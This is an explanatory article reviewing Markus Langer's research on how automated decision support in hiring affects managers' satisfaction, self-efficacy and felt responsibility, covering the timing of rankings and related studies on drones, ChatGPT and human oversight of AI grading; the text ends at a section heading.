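# Markus Langer on how automated decision support changes decision-makers' work

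## What decision support takes over from a hiring manager

A decision support system is software that analyses information and gives a person an evaluation, a ranking or a recommendation, while the person makes the final decision. Judges, physicians and hiring managers use such systems. In hiring, a program may screen résumés or recorded interviews and give the manager a list of the most promising applicants. Markus Langer, professor of work and organizational psychology at the University of Freiburg since February 2024, studies how these systems affect the people who use them. He works between psychology and computer science, in close contact with philosophers and lawyers, according to his University of Freiburg profile, *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer*. He recalled in Langer and Steffen's interview *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer* that his interest began with a master's thesis on AI in hiring.

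In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (online 2020, print 2021) studied how automated decision support changes a manager's job. Most earlier research on automation in management had examined whether the software works, whether it saves time and whether people follow its advice. Automation in factories and cockpits had changed the tasks left to people, and with them people's motivation and well-being. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Langer and his co-authors suspected that the same holds for managers, and tested this in an experiment in which the participants, mostly students, played hiring managers.

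Such a system also affects people other than the manager. In *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, Langer and Landers (2021) reviewed research on "second parties", such as applicants, who are the subject of the decision, and "third parties", who only observe the decision and its effects. They concluded that these people react differently when a human keeps some control over the decision. They also warned that much of the evidence may not generalise because it comes from vignette studies, in which participants respond to a short written scenario. While applicants want to know whether the procedure was fair, the issue for the manager is what kind of work remains.

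The example used throughout follows the task in the experiment. A manager at a telecommunications company has to hire one sales manager from six applicants, each of whom has recorded a short self-presentation. A system has analysed the recordings and rated two applicants A (high fit for the job), two B (medium) and two C (low).

### Four functions, and what each leaves over

Parasuraman and colleagues divide what a machine can do for a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate one heavily and another only a little.

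Without software, the manager listens to six recordings, takes notes, compares them with the job description, picks someone and makes the offer. If the company buys a program that only gathers information, for instance by transcribing the recordings, she reads transcripts instead of listening but still does the rest herself. A program that also analyses information might highlight keywords in the transcripts, such as every mention of sales work. She still compares the applicants, but the software has already partly determined what counts as relevant.

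When the system makes a recommendation, it takes over the weighing from the manager. Developers can train it on past data to separate suitable from unsuitable applicants, or to predict who will perform well, and the manager sees the result as a letter beside each name. She still decides how much to rely on the letters, whether to play the recordings anyway, and whom to hire. If the last function were automated, the system would send the offer too.

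A manager's part in a decision can shrink by degrees. MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises a scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that runs from no automation to full automation. The first step above no automation is decision support, where the system suggests and the human decides and acts. At higher levels, the system decides and acts with the human's agreement, then subject only to the human's veto, and finally alone. The systems that Langer and colleagues have in mind only gather information, analyse it and make recommendations, so the manager still formally makes the whole decision but may no longer do the work that used to lead up to it.

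### Combining by rule and combining in the head

Psychologists have doubted human judgement at exactly this point, the weighing, since Paul Meehl's book on the subject in 1954. The comparison is between "mechanical" combination, which applies the same rule to every case, and "holistic" or "clinical" combination, which a person does in the head. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, show how little a rule needs. Each of five candidates for a management post has four scores on a scale from 1 to 5: an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a biographical questionnaire and a structured interview. The general rule is

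suitability = w₁ × ability + w₂ × conscientiousness + w₃ × biography + w₄ × interview,

where the w's are weights. With every weight at 1, a candidate who scored 4, 5, 3 and 3 gets 15, and the best of the five gets 17. If experts double the weights for ability and interview, the totals become 22 and 25. The same person still wins, although two candidates lower down change places. The interview score may well contain somebody's subjective impression. The rule governs only how the scores come together.

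Rules of this kind tend to predict better than expert judgement. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that had compared both methods on closely matched information. Predictions by rule correlated .44 with later job performance and those by experts .28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were .31 and .16 for success in training, and .42 and .36 for promotion. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and had often seen more information about the applicants than the formula used.

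Inconsistency explains much of the gap. A judge will give past achievements heavy weight for one applicant and little weight for the next, usually without making better predictions. Researchers can estimate a judge's average weights, apply them mechanically to every case, and get better predictions than the judge made. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

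The evidence comes from only seventeen studies, and under the strictest statistical correction the advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes, though it never reversed. The gap between this literature and the manager's A, B and C is a larger problem, because the rules studied are mostly weighted sums and averages of test scores and ratings. Langer and colleagues considered it an open question whether software that extracts its own cues from voice or video predicts as well.

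Managers resist even the simple rules. Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, attributes this to two beliefs. Many people assume that success at work can be predicted almost perfectly, so a formula that openly leaves most of the variation unexplained looks defective, while a hunch has no stated error rate. Many also assume that experience makes a person good at judging candidates, which Highhouse considers a myth, based on research on expert prediction. A manager who holds that belief risks her credibility when she consults an aid. Highhouse reports a survey of 206 human resources professionals, who agreed by more than three to one that tests are effective, and by a similar margin that people learn more from an informal conversation.

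Defenders of intuition often cite Meehl's example of a formula that predicts quite well who will go to the cinema but fails for someone who has just broken a leg, which any onlooker would take into account. Highhouse accepts that such cases exist but thinks they add almost nothing overall. He cites a 1971 study by Robyn Dawes of a four-person university admissions committee. A weighted sum that imitated the committee's ratings correlated .25 with the outcome the members wanted to predict, while everything else that went into their ratings, including any exceptions they spotted, correlated .01. One committee is weak evidence, but Highhouse also cites a later review with much the same conclusion about experts in general. The problem seems to be that people see such exceptions far too often, because they make good stories.

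Some of the resistance is more mundane. In *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) ran two surveys (323 participants in total) and two focus groups to ask practitioners why they seldom use rules. The most common answers were that they had no algorithm available and that the people around them would not accept one. Others said they did not turn their information into numbers, did not believe the research, or thought a mixture of rule and intuition worked best.

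Meijer and colleagues also list loss of autonomy among the explanations for resistance. Neumann and colleagues describe experiments in which people were readier to use an algorithm if they could adjust its predictions. Those people also predicted better than people who relied on intuition alone. Designers can therefore give decision-makers some sense of control without necessarily losing the algorithm's benefit, and they have some choice in how to do so.

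### Before or after the manager has looked

One such choice is when the manager sees the ranking. With support before processing, she sees the system's output before she studies the case. When she opens the file, the letters are beside the six names and the recordings are underneath. She can immediately hire a candidate with an A or treat the letters as one more piece of information. Langer and colleagues expect support before processing to make her decision faster and, if someone has properly validated the system, better.

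Seeing the letters early also has drawbacks. They may act as an anchor, a first value that pulls later judgement towards it, so that she listens carefully to the two A recordings and barely listens to the Cs. People also tend to assume at first that an unfamiliar system is highly reliable, and may follow it without looking for evidence against it. Her pride may suffer too. Experience with early medical systems suggested that users could feel they had little chance to show what they know and were reduced to a "recipient of the machine's solution", a phrase Langer and colleagues take from Silverman (1992).

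Partly for that reason, designers developed support after processing, in which the decision-maker studies the case and makes a first choice, then sees the system's output and may revise that choice. The approach comes mainly from medicine, where a physician reads the scans and commits to a diagnosis before the system gives its own or shows which part of the physician's does not fit the data. Our manager would play all six recordings and choose, say, the fourth applicant before learning that the system rates him B. She might then go back to an applicant rated A whom she had dismissed too quickly.

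When the manager sees the ranking only after making her own choice, it cannot anchor her first impression, and she has her own reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Her first choice may anchor her instead. She saves no time and may well spend more, since she may start again if the ranking differs from her choice. She may also still trust the system too much and, if it is mediocre, abandon a good decision because of it.

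With either timing, the manager still makes the choice. Neumann and colleagues define a judgement as holistic whenever a person makes the final combination of the information, even if that person has seen a formula's prediction. The .44 in the meta-analysis applies to rules that nobody overrode, so it does not predict how well a manager with a ranking will choose.

### What work design theory predicts

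To explain how the two timings affect the manager's experience, Langer and colleagues use work design theory, which explains motivation by the features of the task. Hackman and Oldham gave the theory its classic statement in *Motivation through the Design of Work* (1976) and tested their model on 658 employees. In that model, features of a job produce psychological states that make people want to do the job well for its own sake. Variety, significance and the chance to do a whole piece of work make the work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets them know how they did. People differ in how strongly they respond to a demanding job.

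Langer and colleagues pick out four of these features, or work characteristics, that a ranking could plausibly alter:

- **Autonomy** is the freedom to decide how to go about the task. A list that already shows whom to favour may shrink it.
- **Completeness**, which the literature calls task identity, means doing a job from beginning to end. A manager who only picks between two As may feel that she did the last tenth of it.
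- **Mental demand** is the amount of information a person has to take in, compare and integrate. Later researchers added it to the theory, and the evidence on it is thinner.
- **Feedback** is what the work itself shows people about their performance. Hiring gives very little, because a bad choice may take a year to show.

More autonomy, completeness and feedback generally go with more satisfaction and a stronger sense of responsibility, though some researchers doubt that more is always better. In earlier research that Langer and colleagues cite, autonomy correlated between .27 and .51 with states such as felt responsibility, completeness between .20 and .27, and feedback between .33 and .46. These moderate correlations describe people's jobs, and it is only a reasonable guess that they also hold for a single task on a screen.

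Support before processing should therefore lower the task's mental demand, completeness and autonomy. The manager should decide faster, enjoy the task less, find it more monotonous and feel less responsible for the hire than a manager who works alone or sees the ranking afterwards. Her self-efficacy, her belief that she can do the task well, should not grow with practice, because she has little reason to credit herself with the result. A manager who gets support after processing still does the demanding part of the work herself, so she should resemble a manager without a system on these points.

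Both kinds of support should lead to better choices than no support, though the theory does not strictly determine all of these predictions. Langer and colleagues preregistered their predictions, then changed three of them after more reading. They had at first expected better choices only from support before processing.

Support after processing should be better than working alone because it gives the manager feedback. For example, she has chosen the fourth applicant when the ranking appears and shows him as an A. If she assumes that the system works, she will take the match as a sign that she judged well. She should then enjoy the task more, feel more satisfied with her decision and gain more self-efficacy from one round to the next than a manager who never sees a ranking. But the match only shows that the ranking agrees with her choice, so she should be just as pleased if a poor system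 happened to make the same mistake she did.

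## Satisfaction and confidence in the 2021 hiring experiment

Langer and colleagues measured satisfaction separately from decision quality. A manager can be satisfied with a poor decision. To measure satisfaction, they asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements, such as "This was the right decision", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Participants also earned points for the quality of their decisions, with one point for hiring an applicant with an A, half a point for a B and nothing for a C. Real hiring managers have no such score, so at first their satisfaction depends on how convinced they are of their decision and how they feel about the way they made it.

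The researchers argue that satisfaction with decisions should add to job satisfaction, because managers spend much of their working day making them. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure job satisfaction, and most of their participants were students who did not have hiring jobs.

A person's self-efficacy can also differ from their skill. The researchers measured self-efficacy with two scales, one for the task at hand ("I am convinced that I can be successful in this task"), which they call specific self-efficacy, and one for personnel selection in general. Across all participants, satisfaction correlated with specific self-efficacy (r = .56), but neither correlated much with choosing good applicants (r = .10 and −.09). Nearly everyone chose well, though, and that alone would keep the last two correlations low.

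### How the experiment worked

Langer and colleagues recruited people interested in human resources on social media, on a German university campus and in the town centre. They excluded nine who had dropped out, misunderstood the task, made no effort or had technical trouble, which left 122 participants. Students made up 71% of the sample, and most of them studied psychology or business. The average age was 25.5, and the typical participant had been through three selection procedures as an applicant.

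The researchers randomly assigned 42 participants to work without support, 36 to receive support before processing and 44 to receive it after processing. In the laboratory, each participant read a printed job description and filled five sales manager posts, one per round, choosing each time from six new applicants, each with a recording of about a minute.

No software had analysed the recordings, although participants in both support groups believed it had. The researchers had written the applicants' scripts to fit the job description well, moderately or badly, and 30 speakers learned and recorded them. The A applicants talked about earlier sales jobs, while the C applicants had worked in unrelated fields or lacked the qualifications. In a pilot study, 25 other people read a selection of the scripts and could tell the three levels apart. The ranking was therefore always right, but the researchers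 did not tell the participants this.

Participants rated satisfaction, enjoyment, monotony, felt responsibility and specific self-efficacy after the first, third and fifth rounds. They rated general self-efficacy before the first round and after the last. The support-after group rated satisfaction after the final choice, so they already knew whether the system had agreed with them.

### What differed between the groups

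| | No support | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, rounds 1 / 3 / 5 | 5.89 / 5.61 / 5.65 | 5.98 / 5.56 / 5.74 | 6.06 / 5.98 / 5.93 |
| Specific self-efficacy, round 1 → 5 | 5.21 → 5.21 | 5.23 → 5.50 | 5.30 → 5.74 |
| General self-efficacy, before → after all rounds | 4.62 → 5.07 | 4.44 → 4.78 | 4.61 → 5.30 |
| Felt responsibility, rounds 1 / 3 / 5 | 5.68 / 5.70 / 5.67 | 5.54 / 5.62 / 5.77 | 5.71 / 5.83 / 5.89 |
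| A applicants chosen, rounds 1–3 | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Seconds per round, round 1 → 5 | 423 → 277 | 442 → 260 | 466 → 274 |

The support-after group was more satisfied than the other two groups combined (d = 0.46, interval 0.09 to 0.84). The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The difference was about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale, and participants were all fairly satisfied.

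Specific and general self-efficacy also grew more in the support-after group than in the others (d = 0.49 and 0.51, respectively). This group enjoyed the task somewhat more than the group without support (d = 0.40) but did not find it significantly less monotonous. The support-before group differed little from the others in enjoyment or monotony, although the researchers had expected it to be the most bored.

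Felt responsibility hardly differed either. The predicted drop with early support was only d = 0.13, though the interval, from −0.26 to 0.52, does not rule out a medium-sized effect. Langer and colleagues suggest that all three groups may have felt free in their choice, or that people know they cannot hand responsibility to a system.

Early support did not save a significant amount of time (d = 0.11). Everyone got faster, and by the fifth round the average participant spent about four and a half minutes on recordings that last about six minutes in total. Many people, including those who had no ranking, had evidently stopped listening to the recordings in full.

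In the first three rounds, the two support groups picked slightly more A applicants than the group without support, but the difference was not significant either (p = .07). The researchers left the last two rounds out of the comparison because choices barely varied by then. In round 4, every participant without support hired an A. A task this easy can hide a real benefit, so the experiment is weak evidence that rankings do not improve decisions. In the first round, when the task was still new, 76% of participants without support chose an A, compared with 89% of those with support. Langer and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a possible early benefit for novices.

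Participants did not always follow the system's ranking. In round 2, more than a quarter of those in each support group hired someone the system had not rated A.

### How firm the satisfaction result is

Langer and colleagues changed three predictions after preregistration, including one about satisfaction. They first expected early support to make people less satisfied, but decided that the theory behind this was weak and predicted instead that late support would make people more satisfied. They disclose the change in a footnote. The new prediction came true, but it deserves less credit than if they had made it from the start. The old one would have done badly, since satisfaction averaged over the three ratings was 5.76 in the support-before group and about 5.86 in the other two groups together.

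The reported p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so give p-values about half as large as two-sided tests would. The findings on satisfaction and self-efficacy would still be significant in a two-sided test, but the enjoyment finding would not, because its p-value would rise from .04 to about .08. Its interval (−0.03 to 0.82) already includes zero.

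Participants who saw the ranking early were about as satisfied with their decisions as those who had no support, averaging 5.76 and 5.72 respectively. Langer and colleagues write that participants with early support were comparably less satisfied, and connect this with the poor reception of similar systems in medicine. But this is true only in comparison with the support-after group.

The researchers name several limits. Actual hiring managers have more experience than the participants and may think harder about the consequences of a bad hire. They also work under time pressure, which might make them value a fast ranking more and tempt them to follow it blindly. Hiring is only part of a manager's job, so any effect on overall well-being at work could be small. The researchers found that neither student status nor experience as an applicant changed the conclusions, but only about 35 participants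 were not students. They still suggest that support after processing could lead to "happier workers", although the experiment measured satisfaction in a single laboratory session, not over years in a job.

### Why people liked the later ranking

Langer and colleagues attributed the differences between groups to autonomy, completeness, mental demand and feedback. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure whether participants experienced any difference in these four work characteristics. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an experiment on AI support in a drone task, later measured how much autonomy participants experienced.

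Participants without support listened, compared and chose entirely by themselves, but they were less satisfied than the support-after group. Autonomy, completeness and mental demand were therefore apparently not enough to make people as satisfied as that group. Specific self-efficacy did not change in the group without support, but it rose in the support-before group, against the researchers' prediction. Self-efficacy for the task grew only among people who saw rankings, which suggests that feedback had more effect than autonomy, completeness or mental demand.

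The order must still have played some part, because the support-before group saw the same letters and was less satisfied than the support-after group. A match may feel like feedback only to someone who has already made a choice. People may also like having a second chance to decide. Testing that would have required a fourth group that could reconsider without seeing a ranking.

In 84% of cases, the ranking confirmed the participant's first choice. Langer and colleagues mention that people may like systems that confirm what they already believe, and this alone may explain the result. One statement on the satisfaction scale was "This was the right decision", and a participant who has just seen an A beside her candidate will naturally agree with it more strongly.

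Greater confidence without better choices is not necessarily overconfidence. The system's ranking was always right, so a participant whose choice matched it learned something true about her performance, while someone who chose equally well without support never found out. But participants had no information about the system's reliability, so they could not have distinguished this feedback from a chance match with a bad ranking.

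Later research supports the idea that agreement matters in its own right. The closest test is *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations* (DSS stands for decision support system), by Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues (2026). In this study, 101 people made 40 everyday choices online, such as which shoes to wear for a day in Rome when a thunderstorm might come. After each choice, they saw what a simulated system had chosen and then read the outcome. They rated their satisfaction with the outcome at 68.6 out of 100 when the system had agreed with them and 48.1 when it had not. This gap was about the same whether the outcome was good or bad. The difference in satisfaction between good and bad outcomes was larger, at about 43 points.

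However, in every disagreement that Musicò and colleagues analysed, the system's choice took effect. Participants were therefore reacting to being overruled as well as contradicted, so the 20-point gap is a poor estimate of the gap for managers who keep the final say.

Studies of confidence suggest the same thing without this complication. *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people made a numerical estimate and then saw someone else's. Advice close to their own estimate made them more confident even when they barely changed that estimate. In another experiment, agreement raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it. Advice from AI has similar effects.

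Confidence can also rise for reasons other than agreement. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more self-confidence during the task than people who received none. This resembles the rise in self-efficacy among the participants who saw the ranking early. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, while seeing the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

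### Testing the order on professionals

Two later medical studies tested early and late AI output on people doing tasks close to their own jobs, and neither found the advantage for late support. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output together with the image, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who saw it straight away said the AI increased their confidence more and rated it as more useful.

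This is the opposite of what one would expect from the hiring experiment, but the radiologists were rating the AI's help, not their satisfaction with a finished decision. Agreement with the system may also explain part of the difference. Fogliato and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult images, and the radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, so they more often ended up disagreeing with it. In the hiring experiment, the system agreed with most people who judged first, and people may welcome late output mainly when it confirms their judgment.

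Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*), comparing an AI system that gave its diagnosis before the clinician's with one that gave it afterwards. Of the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, 96% enjoyed working with it, as did 98% of those who saw it second. In the same two groups, 96% and 97% respectively said it had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. With nearly everyone agreeing, these questions could hardly have revealed a difference. Accuracy did not differ significantly either, at 85% and 82%. In both versions the system then compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's and commented on them, so even those who saw its opinion first received feedback on their own reasoning.

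### When the ranking contradicts a good choice

In the hiring experiment, whenever the system contradicted participants, they had overlooked a better applicant. Managers cannot count on this, because hiring software will sometimes give the best applicant a C. Langer and colleagues cite research in which software's scores for application letters correlated between .59 and .68 with human raters' scores, and they cite a similar figure for job interviews.

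Suppose the manager has listened to all six recordings and chosen the fourth applicant, who really is the best. The ranking then shows him as a C. If she keeps him, she may spend months wondering what the system detected that she missed. She could instead switch to one of the As, so that her choice matches the ranking. She may well be more satisfied with that decision, even though it is worse.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how often people changed their choice when the ranking contradicted it. The 44 participants in the support-after group made 220 decisions, and the ranking contradicted about 35 of their first choices. Their final choices suggest that they switched to an A in about 11 of those 35 cases, assuming that nobody abandoned a choice the ranking had confirmed. About two thirds of the time, they kept a weaker applicant even though the ranking was correct. The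 same stubbornness would help our manager keep her good choice, and she might hold on to it more firmly still because what she heard in the recordings supports it. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found that physicians who made their own diagnosis first were better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

It is harder to say how satisfied she would be after sticking with her choice. Langer and colleagues suspect that a less reliable system would confuse people, and that late support would then feel much like early support. Musicò and colleagues included cases in which the participant's choice prevailed over the system's, two in every set of ten, but only as filler, and they left them out of the analysis. Their other results suggest that the system's record would matter, since people minded a contradiction more when the system usually agreed with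 them. A manager used to seeing an A beside her choices may therefore take the C especially badly, even though she is right this time.

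## Control and the sense of responsibility

Suppose the manager hires one of the A applicants, he turns out to be hopeless at selling, and her director asks why she picked him. She is accountable for the hire, meaning that she has to answer to someone else for it. Moral responsibility concerns whether she deserves the blame. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't blame me* that philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible only if her actions helped to cause the outcome and she understood the situation well enough. Felt responsibility is how responsible the manager says she feels, and she may feel more or less responsible than she is.

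A company can hold a recruiter accountable even when she is not morally responsible. If the software removed the best applicants before she opened the file, she could not have known about them or hired them. Faas and colleagues warn that a person with so little control can become a scapegoat.

### How much credit other people give

Managers care about credit as well as blame. Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016), in *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, tested Paul Meehl's 1986 suggestion that experts resist standardised methods because they fear looking dispensable. In the first of two experiments, 468 online workers from 35 occupations read how a human resources manager at their company had filled a post. The descriptions varied in whether the manager used a structured interview, whether she combined the information by rule or by intuition, and whether the new employee did well. Participants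 then rated how much the manager had controlled and caused the decision.

Both kinds of standardisation lowered these ratings considerably. Each accounted for 14% of the variation, according to NeoAcademic's *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by Technology* (2016), and the whole design accounted for 27%. Whether the hire succeeded made almost no difference. A manager who follows a rule would therefore lose credit for a good hire but might also escape some blame for a bad one.

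The second experiment tested reactions to the same methods among 150 people with hiring experience, most of whom supervised staff at the time. They recognised that standardised methods would make them look less in control. The more they expected this, the more they feared that their employer would value them less, and the less willing they were to use the methods. According to NeoAcademic, the effects are probably somewhat smaller in real workplaces than in written scenarios. The experiments also concerned structured interviews and formulas rather than AI software, so it is only an inference that managers who use such software would lose credit in the same way.

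### From other people's view to the manager's own

Langer and colleagues took three questions about responsibility from Nolan and colleagues and reworded them in the first person, for example "I feel responsible for the outcome of this hiring decision." They expected lower ratings with early support, partly because early support should reduce autonomy. A manager who sees the ranking first may also feel that some of the credit belongs to the system. If she hires an applicant ranked A, the ranking may seem to have determined her choice before she began, even if she listened to every recording.

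The three groups nevertheless felt about equally responsible, perhaps because they all felt free to choose or knew they could not hand responsibility to a system. This is compatible with Nolan and colleagues' work, because a manager can feel fully responsible for a hire while her colleagues credit the software.

If participants felt responsible because they were free to choose, taking options away should make them feel less so.

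### Taking options away

Faas, Uth and colleagues, including Langer, restricted people's options in an online experiment with 274 participants. They reported the results on autonomy and performance in *Give Me a Choice* and again in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (2026), and the results on responsibility in *Don't blame me*. All three papers use the same data, so they count as one piece of evidence.

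Participants watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone, along with readings such as battery level, altitude and wind speed. Near the end of each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as a broken camera or an approaching obstacle. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six possible actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

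About a quarter of the participants could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In each of the first nine situations, only one action saved the drone, and the AI never removed it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that the researchers could ask all participants how responsible they felt for the crash.

Participants with one action were faster and more accurate than everyone else, understandably, since that action was always right. They also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than participants with two or six actions. In *Give Me a Choice*, the estimated gap in felt autonomy between one action and six grew from about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale after the first situation to nearly 0.9 after the ninth. The gap in meaningfulness grew from 0.3 to 0.7, although participants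 had used the system for only about ten minutes.

Participants with one action also agreed less with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." They saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had understood less about it. Participants with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to remove ineffective options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

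When the researchers narrowed the choices, they kept the right action and the wrong ones that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. The AI therefore mainly removed actions that few people would have taken. This may be why participants with two actions were not significantly more accurate than those with six, and why they felt no less autonomous. They might have reacted differently if the AI had blocked something they wanted to do.

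In the last situation, no participant could save the drone, but those with six available actions felt more responsible for the crash than those with one. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on appearing to have a choice. This worries Faas and colleagues, because a designer could keep people feeling responsible by giving them "pseudo-choices", options that make no practical difference. They count the option to reject every action as a pseudo-choice, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. Similarly, a manager whose hiring program showed her two applicants and hid four might feel just as responsible for the hire, whether or not the best applicant was among the two.

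The drop in felt responsibility may have another cause besides the lack of choice. Participants given only one action had seen the AI get nine situations right in a row, while most of the others had probably lost several drones through their own mistakes. The first group therefore had good reason to blame the AI when the tenth drone crashed. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility only after that crash, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

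*Don't blame me* is inconsistent about whether the number of actions affected how responsible participants held the AI. According to the abstract, it had no effect for either the AI or its developer. The results section, however, reports a significant difference for the AI between participants with one action and those with six, and none for the developer.

Participants who had a choice attributed responsibility to themselves, the AI and the developer. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that people treat AI as a moral agent, although most philosophers reserve moral agency for humans with the capacities of a typical adult. But the researchers measured each judgement with a single statement, and a participant who agreed that "the system was responsible for the crash" may have meant only that the system caused it.

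Among participants with at least two actions, those who felt more autonomous made better choices, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. This is only a correlation. Participants learned after each situation whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more in control.

In *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues found a similar limit to how much people want a system to decide. They had 102 people look for errors on a laboratory copy of a production line, with an AI that made the decisions either fully or in part. Some automation could make the work more meaningful and increase people's sense of autonomy and competence, but these benefits declined past a certain point. They do not list felt responsibility among the outcomes, so the experiment supports the drone results only on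 autonomy and meaningfulness.

Passalacqua and colleagues recommend systems whose decisions workers can confirm or override. In the drone experiment, participants who had only one action could also confirm or reject it, but they felt the least autonomous. They had nothing else to try if they rejected it. Being able to override a system probably gives people a sense of control only if they have an alternative.

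### Keeping the choice but losing the work

The drone experiment suggests that people feel less responsible only when they have no choice left. Studies of ChatGPT suggest that people can also feel less responsible when they use a tool whose output they can normally reject, rewrite or ignore.

Kares, Hannig and Langer (2026) ran two such studies. In the first, 40 professional software developers used ChatGPT for a programming task, with or without advice on writing prompts. Those who received the advice did worse. The researchers report that ChatGPT was associated with less control, responsibility and enjoyment in both groups. But all the developers used ChatGPT, and the abstract gives no baseline, so the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT made them feel less responsible.

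The second study had a clearer comparison, because 18 psychology graduate students did writing and data analysis tasks both with and without ChatGPT over 13 weeks. When they used it, they felt less in control and less responsible. They also finished faster, but the quality of their work improved only in writing. The sample is very small, and the students were also being trained to use AI during the study, which makes it harder to attribute the changes to ChatGPT alone.

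Larger experiments with separate control groups had similar results. In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann had 138 people do a writing task with or without a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less control and less responsibility. A weaker sense of psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, statistically accounted for the whole effect on responsibility. In *Support Or Substitution*, Freise and Moritz (2026) compared problem-solving with and without ChatGPT among 136 people. ChatGPT improved their performance but reduced their sense of ownership, whether or not they received guidance on prompts.

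People can therefore feel less responsible even when they keep the final choice. When they use ChatGPT, they give up much of the work that leads to the result. Participants in the drone experiment who had only one available action also lost that work, because they had nothing left to figure out. Those with two actions still had to interpret the readings. So the experiment cannot show whether people felt less responsible because they had no choice or because they had contributed so little.

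The hiring experiment fits this second explanation. Early rankings saved no significant time, so participants who had them apparently still listened to recordings and compared applicants. They may have felt equally responsible because they did just as much of the work. A busy manager who hires the first A-rated applicant on the list is just as free to choose, but she contributes much less to the decision and may feel less responsible for it.

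Writing also differs from hiring, and people may feel more ownership of a text than of a choice between six applicants. A better test would use the hiring task itself. Some participants would study all the recordings and then find that the system had left them only one applicant, while others would read summaries the system had prepared and choose freely among the applicants.

### What overseers ask for

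Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied people who had handed most of their work to an AI but were still responsible for the result. They held four workshops with twelve students and researchers in psychology and computer science, all of whom had graded student work before. Each participant had 20 minutes to check the points an AI had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by regrading every answer themselves, and later described this as inefficient and frustrating.

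Participants disagreed about responsibility. One thought that somebody had to be responsible for the grades and that "we can't say it is the AI". Another felt safer because they could share responsibility for the outcome. A participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away from students. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and found the work more pleasant.

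From these discussions the researchers identified four needs. Overseers want to know what their role and responsibilities are and how the AI reaches its decisions. They also want to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other overseers and with the AI. The researchers combined these needs with SMART, a model of work design that groups the features of good work under five headings, and arrived at twelve considerations for designers:

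| Feature of good work | What designers should consider | Example from the grading task |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases, so that no student fails unjustly |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of one's role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Autonomous | Freedom over timing; freedom over method | Options to sort and group answers and decide which to check |
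| Relational | Relationship to other overseers, to the people affected and to the AI | A way to share unusual answers with other tutors |
| Tolerable | Manageable workload; no conflict between roles | Asking the AI to grade again instead of correcting grades by hand |

Some participants chose to give up control when they designed their own interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade, and one separated finding errors from fixing them, because they expected to slip back into grading. During the task they had been free to check the answers however they liked, but were unsure what they were responsible for. Faas and colleagues think this uncertainty weakened their sense of control. Overseers may therefore accept fewer options if the limits make their job clearer, especially if they help set those limits.

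Some participants also wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, partly so that they could share responsibility with it. One group gave it a human name and face. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make overseers biased or too reliant on the AI. On the usual philosophical view, an AI cannot share moral responsibility anyway.

The workshops involved only twelve people, aged 20 to 32, and produced paper designs, so they cannot show that such interfaces would improve oversight. They do suggest a more worthwhile task for the hiring manager than approving a list of As. She could look among the Bs and Cs for applicants the system has underrated, knowing that finding them is her job.

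## Reliance and meaningful human involvement

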